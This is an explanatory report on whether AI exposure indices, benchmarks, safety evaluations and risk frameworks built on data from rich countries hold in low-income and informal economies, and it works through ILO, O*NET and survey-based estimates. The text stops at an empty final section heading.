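# Do AI capability and risk assessments built on rich economies hold elsewhere?

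## What the assessments measure and where they were calibrated

Governments, companies and researchers use several kinds of assessment to judge what artificial intelligence (AI) can do, whose work it could change and how safely it behaves. Most of these assessments come from rich countries. They draw on American job descriptions, English-language test questions and the courts and regulators of North America and Europe, but people now apply the results nearly everywhere. A labour ministry in Nepal or Bangladesh can find an estimate of how many jobs AI could affect in its own country, but the scores behind the estimate are usually based on a list of tasks drawn up for workers in the United States or Poland. Whether such results hold in low-income, informal or multilingual economies depends on the kind of assessment.

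### Four kinds of assessment

An exposure index scores each occupation by how much of its work AI could do or speed up. The score measures technical possibility and does not forecast job loss, because an occupation can score high whether AI would do the worker's tasks (automation) or help the worker do them (augmentation). Most indices start from O\*NET, a database of occupations, tasks and abilities that the US Department of Labor funds. Researchers use it largely because few other countries have anything as detailed (*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*, 2025). People or, increasingly, language models then rate the entries for exposure. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), one of the newest indices, still rates O\*NET tasks by whether a current AI system could at least halve the time a task takes with no loss of quality. To apply the scores in other countries, researchers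 match the American occupation codes to ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations, which most national statistical offices can link to their own classifications.

The main alternative to the American list is Poland's occupational classification. *Interpreting AI Exposure Estimates* (Hurulle and Ekanayake, 2026), a policy note from the Colombo think tank LIRNEasia, reports that O\*NET has about 900 occupations and 19,000 tasks, ISCO-08 has 436 occupations and 3,123 tasks, and the Polish classification has about 2,500 occupations and 29,753 tasks. Gmyrek and colleagues used the Polish classification for the 2025 index of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work. They argue that Poland shares features with both richer and poorer economies. It may, but the World Bank classes Poland as a high-income country, so using its list moves the calibration away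 from the United States but not very near to Malawi. Gaps in the American list can also matter more abroad than at home. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that O\*NET has no separate category for data workers, who help build AI systems and whose jobs American firms often send overseas.

A capability benchmark is a test for AI models with a fixed set of questions or tasks and an agreed way of marking them, so that anyone can compare models. Well-known examples cover competition mathematics and PhD-level science. Most of their questions are in English, so a high score shows how well a model handles English questions that somebody, usually in a rich country, thought worth asking.

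Safety evaluations test how a model behaves when something could go wrong. In a common design, testers send the model harmful requests and count the share it declines (the refusal rate), then send harmless ones and count how many it declines by mistake (over-refusal). Which requests people write, and which they consider harmful, depend on where they live. A list written in California might include many requests about firearms and none about mobile-money fraud. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) argues more generally that the risks safety researchers consider will mirror the priorities of the few economies that build the models, chiefly the United States, China and the United Kingdom. The report infers this from where developers work and does not examine particular safety tests. China is also an upper-middle-income country, so the economies setting these priorities are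 not all rich.

The remaining kind of assessment, the deployment risk framework, is a law, standard or company policy that sets the checks an AI system must pass before and during use. An index is built on data such as a task list, but a framework is based on assumptions about the institutions around the system, such as a regulator with technical staff, auditors for hire, a court that will hear a complaint, and a team to call when something breaks. Poor countries have fewer of these. High-income countries host more than 500 computer security incident response teams, by the World Bank's count, whereas only six low-income countries have one that belongs to the international forum for such teams. By mid-2026 Rwanda was the only low-income country with a published national AI strategy. The same report advises governments with little regulatory capacity to begin with voluntary industry standards,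 such as impact assessments and independent audits. Many of them will probably be borrowing standards written with richer countries in mind.

### Ranking, level and decision

An assessment transfers if it stays accurate in a setting other than the one its makers had in mind. It can get rankings right in the new setting but absolute levels wrong, and a decision based on it can still be wrong when both are right.

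Suppose an index built on American data ranks bookkeepers as more open to AI than bricklayers and gives bookkeepers a score of 60 percent (the numbers here are invented). A ministry in a poorer country adopts it. If bookkeeping there is also more open to AI than bricklaying, the ranking holds. But bookkeepers in that country may spend much of the week on paper receipts and trips to the bank. If their true score is therefore 35 percent, the index's score is too high even though its ranking is right. Even with the corrected score, the ministry may waste money retraining bookkeepers, because their employers lack the reliable power to run the software that would replace them.

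Published evidence is strongest on how the indices rank occupations, but even that evidence is less direct than it looks. *The Privilege of Exposure* (2026) applied three indices, two American and one from the ILO, to 130 occupation groups in India. The two American indices ranked the groups almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.92 (1 means identical order), and each had a correlation of 0.81 to 0.83 with the ILO index. Other researchers found similar correlations when they compared the indices on European data. These results are good evidence that the choice of index has little effect on the order of occupations, but much weaker evidence that the order is right for India, because none of the three scores uses data on Indian workers' tasks. Two indices from high-income countries could agree closely and both misdescribe the work of an Indian clerk.

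Estimated levels of exposure are more prone to error. The World Bank estimates that about 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are open to automation by generative AI, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income countries. A lower share in poorer countries is plausible, since many people there farm, build or sell from stalls. But the size of the gap depends on the exposure scores and the cutoff for "high" exposure, and a modest error in either would change a figure as small as 4.5 percent by a large proportion.

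### How transfer fails

People with the same job title may do different work in different countries. Hurulle and Ekanayake ask whether a paediatrician in the United States has the same tasks as one in a developing Asian country, where patient loads, equipment and scope of practice may differ. They think the assumption that tasks are the same is easier to defend for software engineers than for farmers, whose work depends on soil, climate and local production systems. Applying American scores elsewhere can cause errors in either direction. A clerk who works on paper has fewer tasks that AI could take over than the American score implies, while a nurse who runs a clinic without a doctor may have more tasks that AI could help with.

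Infrastructure may be missing. In Thai clinics, a Google Health tool that screens for a diabetic eye disease rejected more than 20 percent of the images nurses took because the lighting differed from the conditions in which its developers had trained it. The nurses fell back on written medical histories and discharged patients who seemed unlikely to have the disease, according to the World Bank. Any accuracy the developers had measured on usable images did not apply to patients whose images the tool rejected. Lack of electricity or internet access is a more basic obstacle. In 2024, 32 percent of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa had no regular power and 68 percent had no consistent internet access.

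A model may be tested in a different language from the one its users speak. A benchmark score or refusal rate measured in English may not hold in Hausa, and a result in Modern Standard Arabic may not hold in the Egyptian Arabic that people speak at home.

Institutions and professional norms also differ. An AI tool in Nigeria recommended far too many laboratory tests because its developers had trained it on data from high-income countries, where doctors order more tests. A marker who used the American norm would have counted many of those recommendations as correct. Differences between populations can also make a tool perform worse in a new setting. Researchers affiliated with the University of Oxford used UK emergency records to build a model for triaging suspected COVID-19 patients. Its performance fell sharply on data from two hospitals in Viet Nam, where patients differed in age, illness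 and other characteristics. Several of these causes often act at once in real deployments, and one failed pilot seldom shows which of them caused the failure.

### Income groups, informal work and low-resource languages

Most of the research uses "low-income" and "middle-income" as the World Bank defines them. Every July the World Bank sorts economies into four groups by gross national income per person, in US dollars, using a method that smooths out short-term changes in exchange rates. The table shows the current thresholds from Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026), the ILO's shares of informal work as reported in Macao News' *Global employment outlook marred by stalled progress and looming risks*, and the World Bank's figures for ChatGPT use. The columns refer to different years, so a country near a threshold may fall into different groups in different columns.

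| Income group | National income per person, 2025 | Share of workers in informal jobs | Share of internet users on ChatGPT, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $1,175 or less | 90.2% | 0.7% |
| Lower-middle | $1,176 to $4,635 | 83.4% | 4.7% |
| Upper-middle | $4,636 to $14,375 | 53% | 5.8% |
| High | more than $14,375 | no figure for the group | nearly 25% |

The income groups are imprecise. About 11 percent of the 218 economies now count as low-income, down from 30 percent in 1987, but some moves between groups have little to do with how people live. Togo rose to lower-middle-income status in July 2026 mainly because new census results cut its estimated population by 11.7 percent, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026). An average for "lower-middle-income countries" also combines Togo with India, and a finding from one may not hold in the other.

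Informal work is work outside labour law, social insurance or business registration, and it includes most self-employment in poor countries. Our World in Data's *Share of workers in informal employment* (2026) explains that informality is a feature of the job, not the person, and that the statistics exclude illegal activity. National surveys differ in design, so small differences between countries mean little. Informal jobs made up 57.8 percent of employment worldwide in 2024, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and employment*, and the ILO expects about 2.1 billion people to hold them in 2026. *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply* (Lennon, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten workers in sub-Saharan Africa are informal, compared with 3.6 percent in Northern, Southern and Western Europe.

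Occupational databases suit jobs with clear boundaries. A vegetable seller who buys her own stock, gives credit to regular customers and keeps the accounts in her head does the tasks of several occupations under one occupation code. Surveys of firms can miss her. The World Bank's survey of AI adoption found that about 40 percent of firms in Kenya and Nigeria used AI by 2025, roughly the American rate, but it covered only formal firms with at least five employees. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, nearly 90 percent of workers are in firms with fewer than ten employees, and more than half work for themselves.

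A low-resource language is one with little digital text for training and testing models, however many people speak it. Hausa, with 94 million speakers in Nigeria, is low-resource, as are Swahili and Zulu. Catalan, Finnish and Swedish count as high-resource because they have so much text online. People in Africa speak more than 2,000 languages, and many of them are also low-resource. By the World Bank's 2026 counts, English accounts for about 43 percent of the web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and about 61 percent of the training data sets on Hugging Face, a large repository of AI models and data. Where there is little text to train a model on, there is also little to write a test from. Dialects have even less written material.

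### Why the question matters now

AI has reached poorer countries much faster than earlier technologies did. The steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, more than 70 percent of its traffic came from the United States, but within six months middle-income countries accounted for half of the global total, according to the *World Development Report 2026*. Traffic shares do not measure how long adoption took, but the report also has a closer comparison. Internet use reached 3 percent of the population in developing countries six years later than in developed countries, while for ChatGPT the delay was five months.

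The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) puts middle-income countries' share of traffic at "more than 40%" by mid-2025. The difference from the earlier figure of half may reflect a real decline or a different way of counting. Even half of the traffic is less than their proportional share, because these countries hold well over half of the world's people. The rates in the table show how little of this use reaches low-income countries.

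The World Bank's 2026 report came out nearly four years after ChatGPT, and the Bank describes it as the first comprehensive assessment of what AI means for the 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries. The report notes how little information was available. Hurulle and Ekanayake also find few studies of actual adoption and productivity in Asia and other poorer regions. Until more studies exist, governments in those countries will keep planning with numbers that nobody has checked against local work.

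## Exposure indices that give every country the same job scores

Many estimates of how AI could affect work in poorer countries rely on occupation scores that researchers set once and apply unchanged everywhere. The only country-specific input is the number of people who work under each matching ISCO-08 code.

### Scores from abilities

*Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2021) introduced an index that scores occupations by the abilities they require. The index links ten applications of AI, including image recognition, translation, language modelling and real-time video games, to the 52 human abilities that O\*NET uses to describe jobs, such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness. A crowd of online raters judged how closely each application relates to each ability.

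Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, set out the arithmetic. The exposure of an ability, Aⱼ, is the sum of its ten relatedness ratings. The score of occupation k is then a weighted average over the abilities:

Σⱼ (Aⱼ × Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ) ÷ Σⱼ (Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ)

Lⱼₖ is the prevalence of ability j in the occupation, and Iⱼₖ is its importance. Seamans (2024) illustrated the effect with surgeons and slaughterers. Both need dexterity and a steady hand, but reasoning and problem solving matter only for the surgeons. Slaughterers and meat packers are at the 2nd percentile of the index, while genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries are at the top.

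The weights L and I in this formula describe American jobs. How much oral comprehension a clerk's job requires may well vary by country, though the relation between speech recognition and oral comprehension hardly does. These weights also seem to determine most of the result. When Felten and colleagues kept only language modelling out of the ten applications, the new scores had a correlation of 0.979 with the old ones. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) still uses the method, applying it to 16 robotic capabilities and the same 52 O\*NET abilities, with a language model in place of the human raters.

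### Scores from tasks

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, rated tasks instead of abilities. For each of 19,265 O\*NET tasks, they asked whether a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time the task takes with no loss of quality. A task scores 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if the model would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with core tasks counting double. The ratings came from the researchers, from contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, and from GPT-4.

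Giving software-dependent tasks a weight of one half has a large effect on the results. By the human ratings, 3 percent of American workers have more than half of their tasks exposed if software-dependent tasks are excluded, and up to 49 percent do if those tasks count in full. *Who Counts as Exposed?* argues that no data can settle the right weight, because it reflects how much credit to give for software that nobody has built yet. The same weight is probably too high in a small, poor market, where firms have less reason to build the software.

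Eloundou and colleagues concede that their raters knew language models better than they knew the jobs. The study's American wage and employment data also mostly leave out self-employed and informal workers, so even in the United States the results best describe formal employees. *Who Counts as Exposed?* reports that researchers still used the 2023 scores in employment studies in 2026, although current systems can use a browser and office software. The old scores are probably too low in every country for tasks done with those tools.

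### Scores from Polish tasks

*Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025) combined the judgments of workers, experts and language models to build the ILO's 2025 index. The ILO worked with NASK, a Polish state research institute. The researchers sampled 2,861 of the 29,753 tasks in the Polish classification to represent nine broad occupational groups, then surveyed 1,640 people working in Poland. Each respondent rated how far generative AI could automate each of 35 tasks from their own group, on a scale from 0 to 100.

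These groups are very broad, so respondents mostly rated other people's work. For 91.5 percent of the tasks, they did not report doing anything similar in their own jobs. Half of the respondents had never used generative AI.

Experts from the ILO, NASK and the Polish labour ministry reviewed 608 of the tasks and often disagreed with the workers' scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, they lowered welding from 0.43 to 0.05 and raised drawing up a household budget from 0.37 to 0.64. Two language models then each proposed a final score based on the workers' and experts' scores, and the researchers averaged the two. The same models adjusted the scores of the other 2,253 tasks, using the corrected scores of similar tasks as a guide.

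In the last step, a language model used the 2,861 corrected scores as examples to predict scores for the tasks listed in ISCO-08. The researchers reviewed by hand the 364 tasks whose scores had moved most since the ILO's 2023 index. As a check, they predicted scores for the full Polish task list. Occupation scores based on the two lists had a correlation of 0.92, which is good evidence that the predictions are stable, but not that either list describes work in Burundi.

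The index sorts occupations into four "gradients" of exposure, based on the mean and standard deviation of each occupation's task scores.

| Gradient | Mean task score | Condition on the spread | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 or more | Mean minus one standard deviation is at least 0.5 | Most tasks are highly exposed |
| 3 | 0.5 to below 0.6 | None in practice | Exposure is significant but varies by task |
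| 2 | 0.4 to below 0.5 | Mean plus one standard deviation is at least 0.5 | Some tasks are exposed and others are not |
| 1 | Below 0.4 | Mean plus one standard deviation is at least 0.5 | A few tasks are exposed in a job that still depends on people |

Only 13 occupations are in gradient 4, and most of them are clerical, such as data entry clerks and typists. The gradients cover 112 occupations in all, and the ILO counts everyone who works in them as exposed. All tasks in an occupation have equal weight, because neither ISCO-08 nor the Polish list records how often workers do them.

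Gmyrek and colleagues acknowledge that tasks can vary significantly between countries, which limits the index's use abroad. They chose Poland as a middle case but say it represents the upper threshold of automation potential, since computers and internet access are widespread there.

### From job codes to a national figure

The ILO's scores already use ISCO-08 codes, but American scores need to be converted. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) maps O\*NET's detailed codes to the 2018 version of the standard American classification, then to its 2010 version, and then to four-digit ISCO-08 occupations. It averages the resulting scores into 40 two-digit groups, the level at which most countries publish employment data.

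Codes often do not match one to one, and at each step the researchers take a simple average of all the matches. Suppose one ISCO-08 occupation matches two American ones, with scores of 0.2 and 0.6. It gets 0.4 in every country, even one where nearly everyone under that code does the job scored 0.2. The two-digit groups cause a similar problem, since one of them combines lawyers with musicians. Demombynes, Langbein and Weber (2025), in *The Exposure of Workers to Artificial Intelligence in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, avoided the two-digit groups by using labour force surveys with four-digit codes, but they could do this for only 25 countries.

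National exposure is the average of the occupation scores, weighted by employment:

nᵢ = Σⱼ (cᵢⱼ × eⱼ) ÷ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ

In this formula, cᵢⱼ is the number of people in country i who work in occupation j, and eⱼ is the occupation's score, which is the same for every country.

A simplified example of the formula uses two kinds of job, with invented scores of 0.45 for office work (managers, professionals, technicians and clerks) and 0.15 for everything else. Office work accounts for 61 percent of jobs in the United States, 14 percent in India and 5 percent in Mozambique. American exposure is then 0.61 × 0.45 + 0.39 × 0.15, or about 0.33.

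| Country | Office work as a share of jobs | Exposure in the illustration | Estimate by Murugan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61% | 0.33 | 0.323 |
| India | 14% | 0.19 | 0.217 |
| Mozambique | 5% | 0.17 | 0.162 |

The illustration's two invented scores give results close to an estimate that uses 40 occupational groups, so the share of office work must account for most of the differences between these countries. The formula weights jobs by the number of workers, but it could weight them by pay instead. That would raise India's figure in the illustration from 0.19 to 0.24, because office workers there hold 14 percent of the jobs but earn 30 percent of the wages.

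### What the estimates show

In the ILO's 2025 estimates, 34 percent of workers in high-income countries are in exposed occupations, compared with 11 percent in low-income countries and about one in four worldwide. Women are more exposed than men, especially in high-income countries, where gradient 4 includes 9.6 percent of women's jobs and 3.5 percent of men's. Gmyrek and colleagues present these shares as upper limits on the employment that AI could affect.

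The income groups rank in the same order as in the ILO's 2023 index, but the levels have changed. The three categories of affected jobs added up to 31.5 percent of world employment in 2023, while the four gradients now add up to 23.8 percent. Part of the drop comes from new definitions and part from new scores, neither of which reflects a change in the world's jobs.

Murugan and colleagues applied the ILO's scores to 141 countries. Luxembourg, with its large financial sector, has the highest exposure at 0.37, and Burundi has the lowest at 0.14. China, Canada and Saudi Arabia are missing because the ILO lacks detailed enough employment data for them. Women are more exposed than men in 126 of the 138 countries with reliable data by sex, mainly because more of them work in offices and sales. In the Philippines, for example, exposure is 0.30 for women and 0.22 for men. India is an exception,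 at 0.20 for women and 0.22 for men, because so many Indian women work in farming and household enterprises.

The share of white-collar jobs (called office work above) explains 91 percent of the variation in exposure between countries, while national income explains 77 percent. Much of the first figure follows from how exposure is calculated. The index gives white-collar jobs higher scores than most others, and national exposure is an average of those scores, so a country with more white-collar jobs will nearly always have higher exposure. The researchers also found that countries with higher exposure tend to use AI more, but this relationship largely reflects income and the white-collar share.

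Exposure levels for the poorest countries depend heavily on a few low scores. Subsistence farmers, fishers, hunters and gatherers account for 69 percent of Burundi's total exposure, or about 0.10 of its 0.14. If their true score were half as large, Burundi's exposure would fall by about a third. The ILO's raters also disagreed about farm work, among other work, with experts consistently giving it lower scores than workers did. The ILO's shares don't depend on low scores in the same way, because an occupation outside the four gradients adds nothing to them.

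Demombynes and colleagues found the same order of income groups with the ability-based index. On a scale from 0 to 100, average exposure is 62 in the United States, 49 in upper-middle-income countries, 44 in lower-middle-income countries and 37 in low-income countries. These figures can support a ranking, but ratios between them have no clear meaning, because the original index has no natural zero. The researchers rescaled it so that the lowest-scoring occupation, dancers and choreographers, has a score of 0. The scores of 37 and 62 therefore don't mean that workers in low-income countries have 60 percent of American exposure.

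### What a fixed score assumes

Because each job has the same score everywhere, any difference between two countries in these estimates comes from their mix of jobs. If scores could vary, the gap would also include differences in exposure within the same job, such as between a Mozambican clerk and an American clerk, added up over all occupations. Fixed scores set that part to zero by assumption. The same applies to the gap between women and men, who may do different tasks under the same job title.

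Murugan and colleagues acknowledge this, but suggest that differences between workers in one occupation may matter less than differences between the occupations that a two-digit group combines. That may be true, but the estimates still have both sources of error. Demombynes and colleagues think American scores will tend to overstate exposure in poorer countries, because an occupation usually involves more sophisticated tasks in the United States than in a developing country. If they are right, the true gap in exposure between rich and poor countries is wider than the published one.

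The researchers looked at farming to check for problems with using the same job scores in every country. The average score of people who work in agriculture is 41 in the United States and 27 in low-income countries. Nearly half of the American workers are classed as production managers, while the largest groups in low-income countries are subsistence farmers and crop labourers. The researchers find this somewhat reassuring because it shows that detailed job codes pick up differences within a sector. But this compares people with different codes, so it doesn't show whether people with the same code do the same work. Part of the gap may also come from how jobs are labelled, because the American classification counts farmers who run their own farms as managers.

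The main defence of fixed scores is that different indices produce similar rankings. When Murugan and colleagues recalculated national exposure with the scores of Eloundou and colleagues and with another American index, the country rankings had correlations of 0.993 and 0.990 with the ranking based on the ILO's scores. The choice of index also makes little difference to the ranking of Indian occupations. This agreement is surprising at first sight, since *Who Counts as Exposed?* cites a systematic review in which different methods often reached contradictory conclusions.

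The illustration with two kinds of job helps to explain it. If the scores change from 0.45 and 0.15 to 0.60 and 0.12, exposure becomes 0.41 in the United States, 0.19 in India and 0.14 in Mozambique. American exposure rises from twice Mozambique's to nearly three times, but the order of the countries stays the same. With two kinds of job, the order can't change as long as office work has the higher score, because it depends only on the share of office jobs. With 40 groups it can change, but all three indices score office work highly and use the same employment data, so one would expect them to agree closely even if the scores fitted some countries badly.

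Differences within jobs would have to be very large to reverse the order of countries that are far apart. In the original illustration, American office work would have to score about 0.17 instead of 0.45 for the United States to fall to Mozambique's level. The broad ranking of rich countries above poor ones is therefore fairly safe, but the order of countries with similar job mixes is less certain. Suppose office work makes up 30 percent of jobs in one country and 20 percent in another. With the original scores, their exposure is 0.24 and 0.21. If office workers in the first country mostly handle paper, and their true score is 0.25, that country's exposure is really 0.18 and it belongs below the second. Both sets of invented scores would still agree perfectly in placing it above. Only data on what office workers in the two countries actually do could reveal the mistake.

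## Skills surveys that ask what workers do in the same job

Two international surveys give direct evidence on whether people with the same job title do the same work in different countries. The OECD runs the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC), mostly in high- and middle-income countries. PIAAC tests adults' literacy and numeracy, and asks how often they do things such as read manuals, fill in forms or write computer code at work. The World Bank's STEP survey asks similar but simpler questions of urban residents in low- and middle-income countries. Researchers can use the answers to calculate a separate exposure score for an occupation in each country.

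### From survey answers to exposure scores

An early attempt, *Artificial Intelligence and Employment* (2022), adapted Felten and colleagues' ability-based index to 23 OECD countries. The researchers decided by hand which abilities each of 33 PIAAC tasks required. This left out 17 physical and sensory abilities because none of the tasks required them.

In *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025) replaced the hand-made links with statistical ones and extended the method to much poorer countries. For each ability, they multiplied its importance in an occupation by its prevalence there, using O\*NET's figures. They then used a regression to find which PIAAC answers best predicted the result among American respondents. The 18 questions they used cover supervision, teamwork, presentations, planning, difficult problems, physical work, several kinds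 of reading and arithmetic, and the use of email, spreadsheets and programming languages.

They kept 35 of the 52 abilities, each linked to between three and eight questions. The score of worker i in occupation o is then:

Eᵢ = Σⱼ (Aⱼ × Σₙ βⱼₙQₙᵢ) ÷ Yₒ

Aⱼ is the exposure of ability j in the original index, and Qₙᵢ is the worker's answer to question n. The weight βⱼₙ measures how strongly that answer predicts ability j among Americans, and Yₒ is the number of abilities relevant to the occupation. An American and a Ghanaian in the same occupation can therefore have different scores only if they answered the questions differently.

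Across broad American occupations, the new scores correlated at 0.91 with the original index and 0.92 with the scores of Eloundou and colleagues. The 18 survey questions can therefore stand in for O\*NET's much longer description of American jobs, but this isn't evidence that they can do so in other countries, because the researchers chose the weights to fit American data.

The method replaces the assumption that clerks everywhere do the same tasks with the assumption that the same answer implies the same abilities everywhere, which is easier to believe for some abilities than for others. In the PIAAC version, the estimate for written comprehension depends on only three answers: how often someone gives presentations, plans their own activities and uses email. The email question contributes to the estimates for 31 of the 35 abilities. Using email every day adds 0.18 to a worker's predicted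 reliance on oral comprehension, while giving presentations every day adds only 0.11. A trader who bargains aloud all day but never sends an email would therefore get too low a score for oral comprehension.

The researchers applied the method to 53 countries, using PIAAC, STEP and a similar survey of Chinese cities. They then predicted scores for 55 more countries from national figures such as GDP per person, urbanisation and internet use. The 108 countries account for about 89 percent of world employment. But the researchers made no predictions for countries poorer than Kenya, the poorest in the survey sample, so Burundi and Mozambique have no scores. The predicted scores are also not further evidence that exposure rises with income, because income was used to predict them.

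### A wider gap between rich and poor countries

With the original index, average exposure in the poorest countries of the sample is about 0.5 US standard deviations below the American average. (A US standard deviation measures how widely scores vary among American workers.) With country-specific scores, the gap is about 0.8. To check whether the new questions alone had caused the change, Lewandowski and colleagues gave every country the American scores from PIAAC, and the gap was then close to the original one. These results support the suspicion of Demombynes and colleagues that American scores overstate exposure in poorer countries.

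The error is largest for managers, professionals and technicians, whose exposure rises clearly with national income. Clerks have the highest exposure in every country income group. Their scores vary little with national income, except in the richest countries, where scores are much higher. A fixed score may therefore be a better guide to a Kenyan clerk's exposure than to a Kenyan manager's. Exposure has no consistent relationship with national income for cleaners, labourers and others in elementary occupations.

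The surveys also show that women are less exposed than men in the same occupation. Without controlling for occupation, women's exposure was 0.11 points higher than that of men with similar education and literacy. Among people in the same detailed occupational group, it was 0.13 points lower. Fixed-score estimates probably overstate women's exposure because they can't capture differences in the tasks men and women do within an occupation. But most of the countries behind this result are rich, so it may not hold in India or Ghana.

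Lewandowski and colleagues attribute 24 to 45 percent of the variation in exposure between countries to the use of information and communications technology, which they measure by the share of workers in each sector who use computers. Occupations account for about 19 percent and human capital, including literacy, for about 17 percent. The estimate for technology is lowest when the model also includes the Human Capital Index, a national measure of health and schooling, because countries with more computers also tend to have better schools. These are correlations, and part of the link with computers exists because the exposure score itself includes answers about email, spreadsheets and programming.

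Even so, computers explain only some of the differences between particular countries. About 75 percent of American workers use a computer, compared with 58 percent in the Chinese survey. The model associates a gap of that size with a 0.10-point difference in exposure, or 15 percent of the exposure gap between the two countries.

### How much of the gap comes from tasks

Shift-share decomposition can separate the effect of a country's job mix on AI exposure from the effect of what people do in each job. Suppose office work makes up 61 percent of American jobs and has an exposure score of 0.45, while other work scores 0.15. In Country X, office work makes up 14 percent of jobs and scores 0.30, while other work scores 0.12. (All the scores are invented.) Average exposure is then 0.333 in the United States and 0.145 in Country X.

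| Part of the gap | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Job mix | (0.14 − 0.61) × 0.45 + (0.86 − 0.39) × 0.15 | −0.141 |
| Tasks | 0.61 × (0.30 − 0.45) + 0.39 × (0.12 − 0.15) | −0.103 |
| Interaction | (0.14 − 0.61) × (0.30 − 0.45) + (0.86 − 0.39) × (0.12 − 0.15) | +0.056 |
| Total | 0.145 − 0.333 | −0.188 |

The job-mix part changes the shares of jobs but keeps American scores, and the tasks part does the reverse. The tasks part therefore applies Country X's lower office score to 61 percent of workers, although only 14 percent of people there work in offices. This overstates how much lower scores reduce the country's average, and the interaction corrects for it.

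An index with fixed scores would use American scores for both kinds of work and put Country X at 0.192, which is 0.047 too high, or about a third above the true figure. The error is the sum of the tasks part and the interaction. Tasks therefore account for 55 percent of the gap when weighted by American job shares, but only 25 percent when weighted by Country X's.

Lewandowski and colleagues did this calculation for each country in their survey data, then measured how much each part contributed to the variance in exposure between countries. In their results section, differences in tasks within occupations account for 78 percent, the job mix for 31 percent and the interaction for minus 9 percent. The introduction gives 78 and 22 percent, apparently because it adds the interaction to the job mix. Adding it to tasks instead would give 69 and 31 percent, so task differences account for more of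 the variance either way.

The split is less certain than these figures suggest. *Workers' exposure to AI across development* (2025), an earlier version of the same paper from March, attributed only about 47 percent of the variation to tasks, compared with 78 percent in the later version. A fixed index also already shows 0.5 of the 0.8 standard deviations in a poor country's gap, so it misses much less than 78 percent of that gap. The 78 percent is a share of the variance across all the surveyed countries. Many of these are rich countries with similar job mixes, where differences in tasks are likely to account for most of what variation there is.

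### A second test with the ILO's scores

Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), in *Disruption without Dividend?*, used PIAAC and STEP to test the ILO's 2025 index in 46 countries. They first had to make the two surveys comparable, because PIAAC usually asks how often someone does a task, while STEP often asks only whether they do it. Many STEP respondents also gave no answer about reading at work, including 63 percent in Ghana and 56 percent in Sri Lanka. In PIAAC countries, less than 1 percent of answers were missing.

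*Technology and the Task Content of Jobs across the Development Spectrum* (Caunedo, Keller and Shin, 2022) links the PIAAC and STEP surveys through their questions about computer use at work, which are worded the same in both and which almost everyone answers. It uses PIAAC to estimate how other tasks vary with computer use in each broad occupation, then predicts the tasks of STEP workers from their computer use. The method assumes that Ghanaian professionals who use computers as much as Belgian professionals also do about as much reading and problem solving.

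To test this assumption, the researchers let the relationship between computer use and tasks vary with national income. The differences were often statistically significant, but the predicted scores hardly changed. The predictions also correlated strongly with STEP workers' answers about their tasks, except for manual work. Tasks varied with income in a similar way among PIAAC countries, where no prediction was needed. These results support the method fairly well, though the comparison with workers' answers excludes people who skipped the reading questions.

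The study did not measure exposure to AI, but it found a similar pattern in the tasks workers do. Non-routine analytical work, defined here as reading and solving problems that take at least half an hour of thought, is more common in rich countries. It rises with income more than three times as steeply when researchers use each country's own tasks instead of O\*NET's. Differences within occupations contribute more to this relationship than differences in job mix. Earlier research cited by Caunedo and colleagues found that tasks in many European countries were similar to those in O\*NET, so American scores may transfer well to Europe but not to Ghana.

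Gmyrek and colleagues found that workers in poorer countries did less analytical work, even in occupations with the same ILO score. In high-income countries, analytical work increased from the first to the third of the ILO's exposure gradients. In middle-income countries, it was less common and increased less. More detailed data from seven high-income countries showed smaller differences. For example, Polish workers used computers less than Belgian workers in jobs with low exposure, but the gap narrowed as exposure rose.

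The researchers then adjusted the ILO's scores. They estimated how an occupation's score related to computer use, routine manual work, analytical work and interpersonal work across all 46 countries, and used this relationship to predict a new score for each occupation in each country. For example, if the ILO gave an occupation 0.5 but workers in Laos reported tasks more typical of jobs that score 0.35, the adjusted score for Laos would be 0.35.

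After the adjustment, exposure rose more consistently with national income. Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell significantly in the ranking, while Japan and Singapore rose. Fixed scores can therefore misplace individual countries even if they correctly show that rich countries are generally more exposed than poor ones. They may also misrank occupations within a country. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which uses scores from a language model, the ranking of occupations correlates with the American ranking at 0.95 in rich countries but only 0.76 in low-income countries.

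The ILO test is limited as independent evidence. It uses the same two surveys as Lewandowski and colleagues, and in STEP countries, which include Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka, the three other task measures are predicted from computer use. Computer use therefore determines the whole adjusted score there. These countries fall in the ranking mainly because their workers use computers less than workers in similar jobs elsewhere.

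The adjustment also doesn't produce a corrected share of exposed workers, because the researchers did not reassign occupations to the ILO's gradients. They conclude that standard indices probably overstate exposure in poorer countries, but they don't estimate how much lower the ILO's figure of 11 percent for low-income countries should be. Their own unadjusted figure is about 15 percent. Both figures use the same occupation scores, so the choice of countries and the treatment of employment data can also change the share considerably.

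### Weak coverage of the poorest workers

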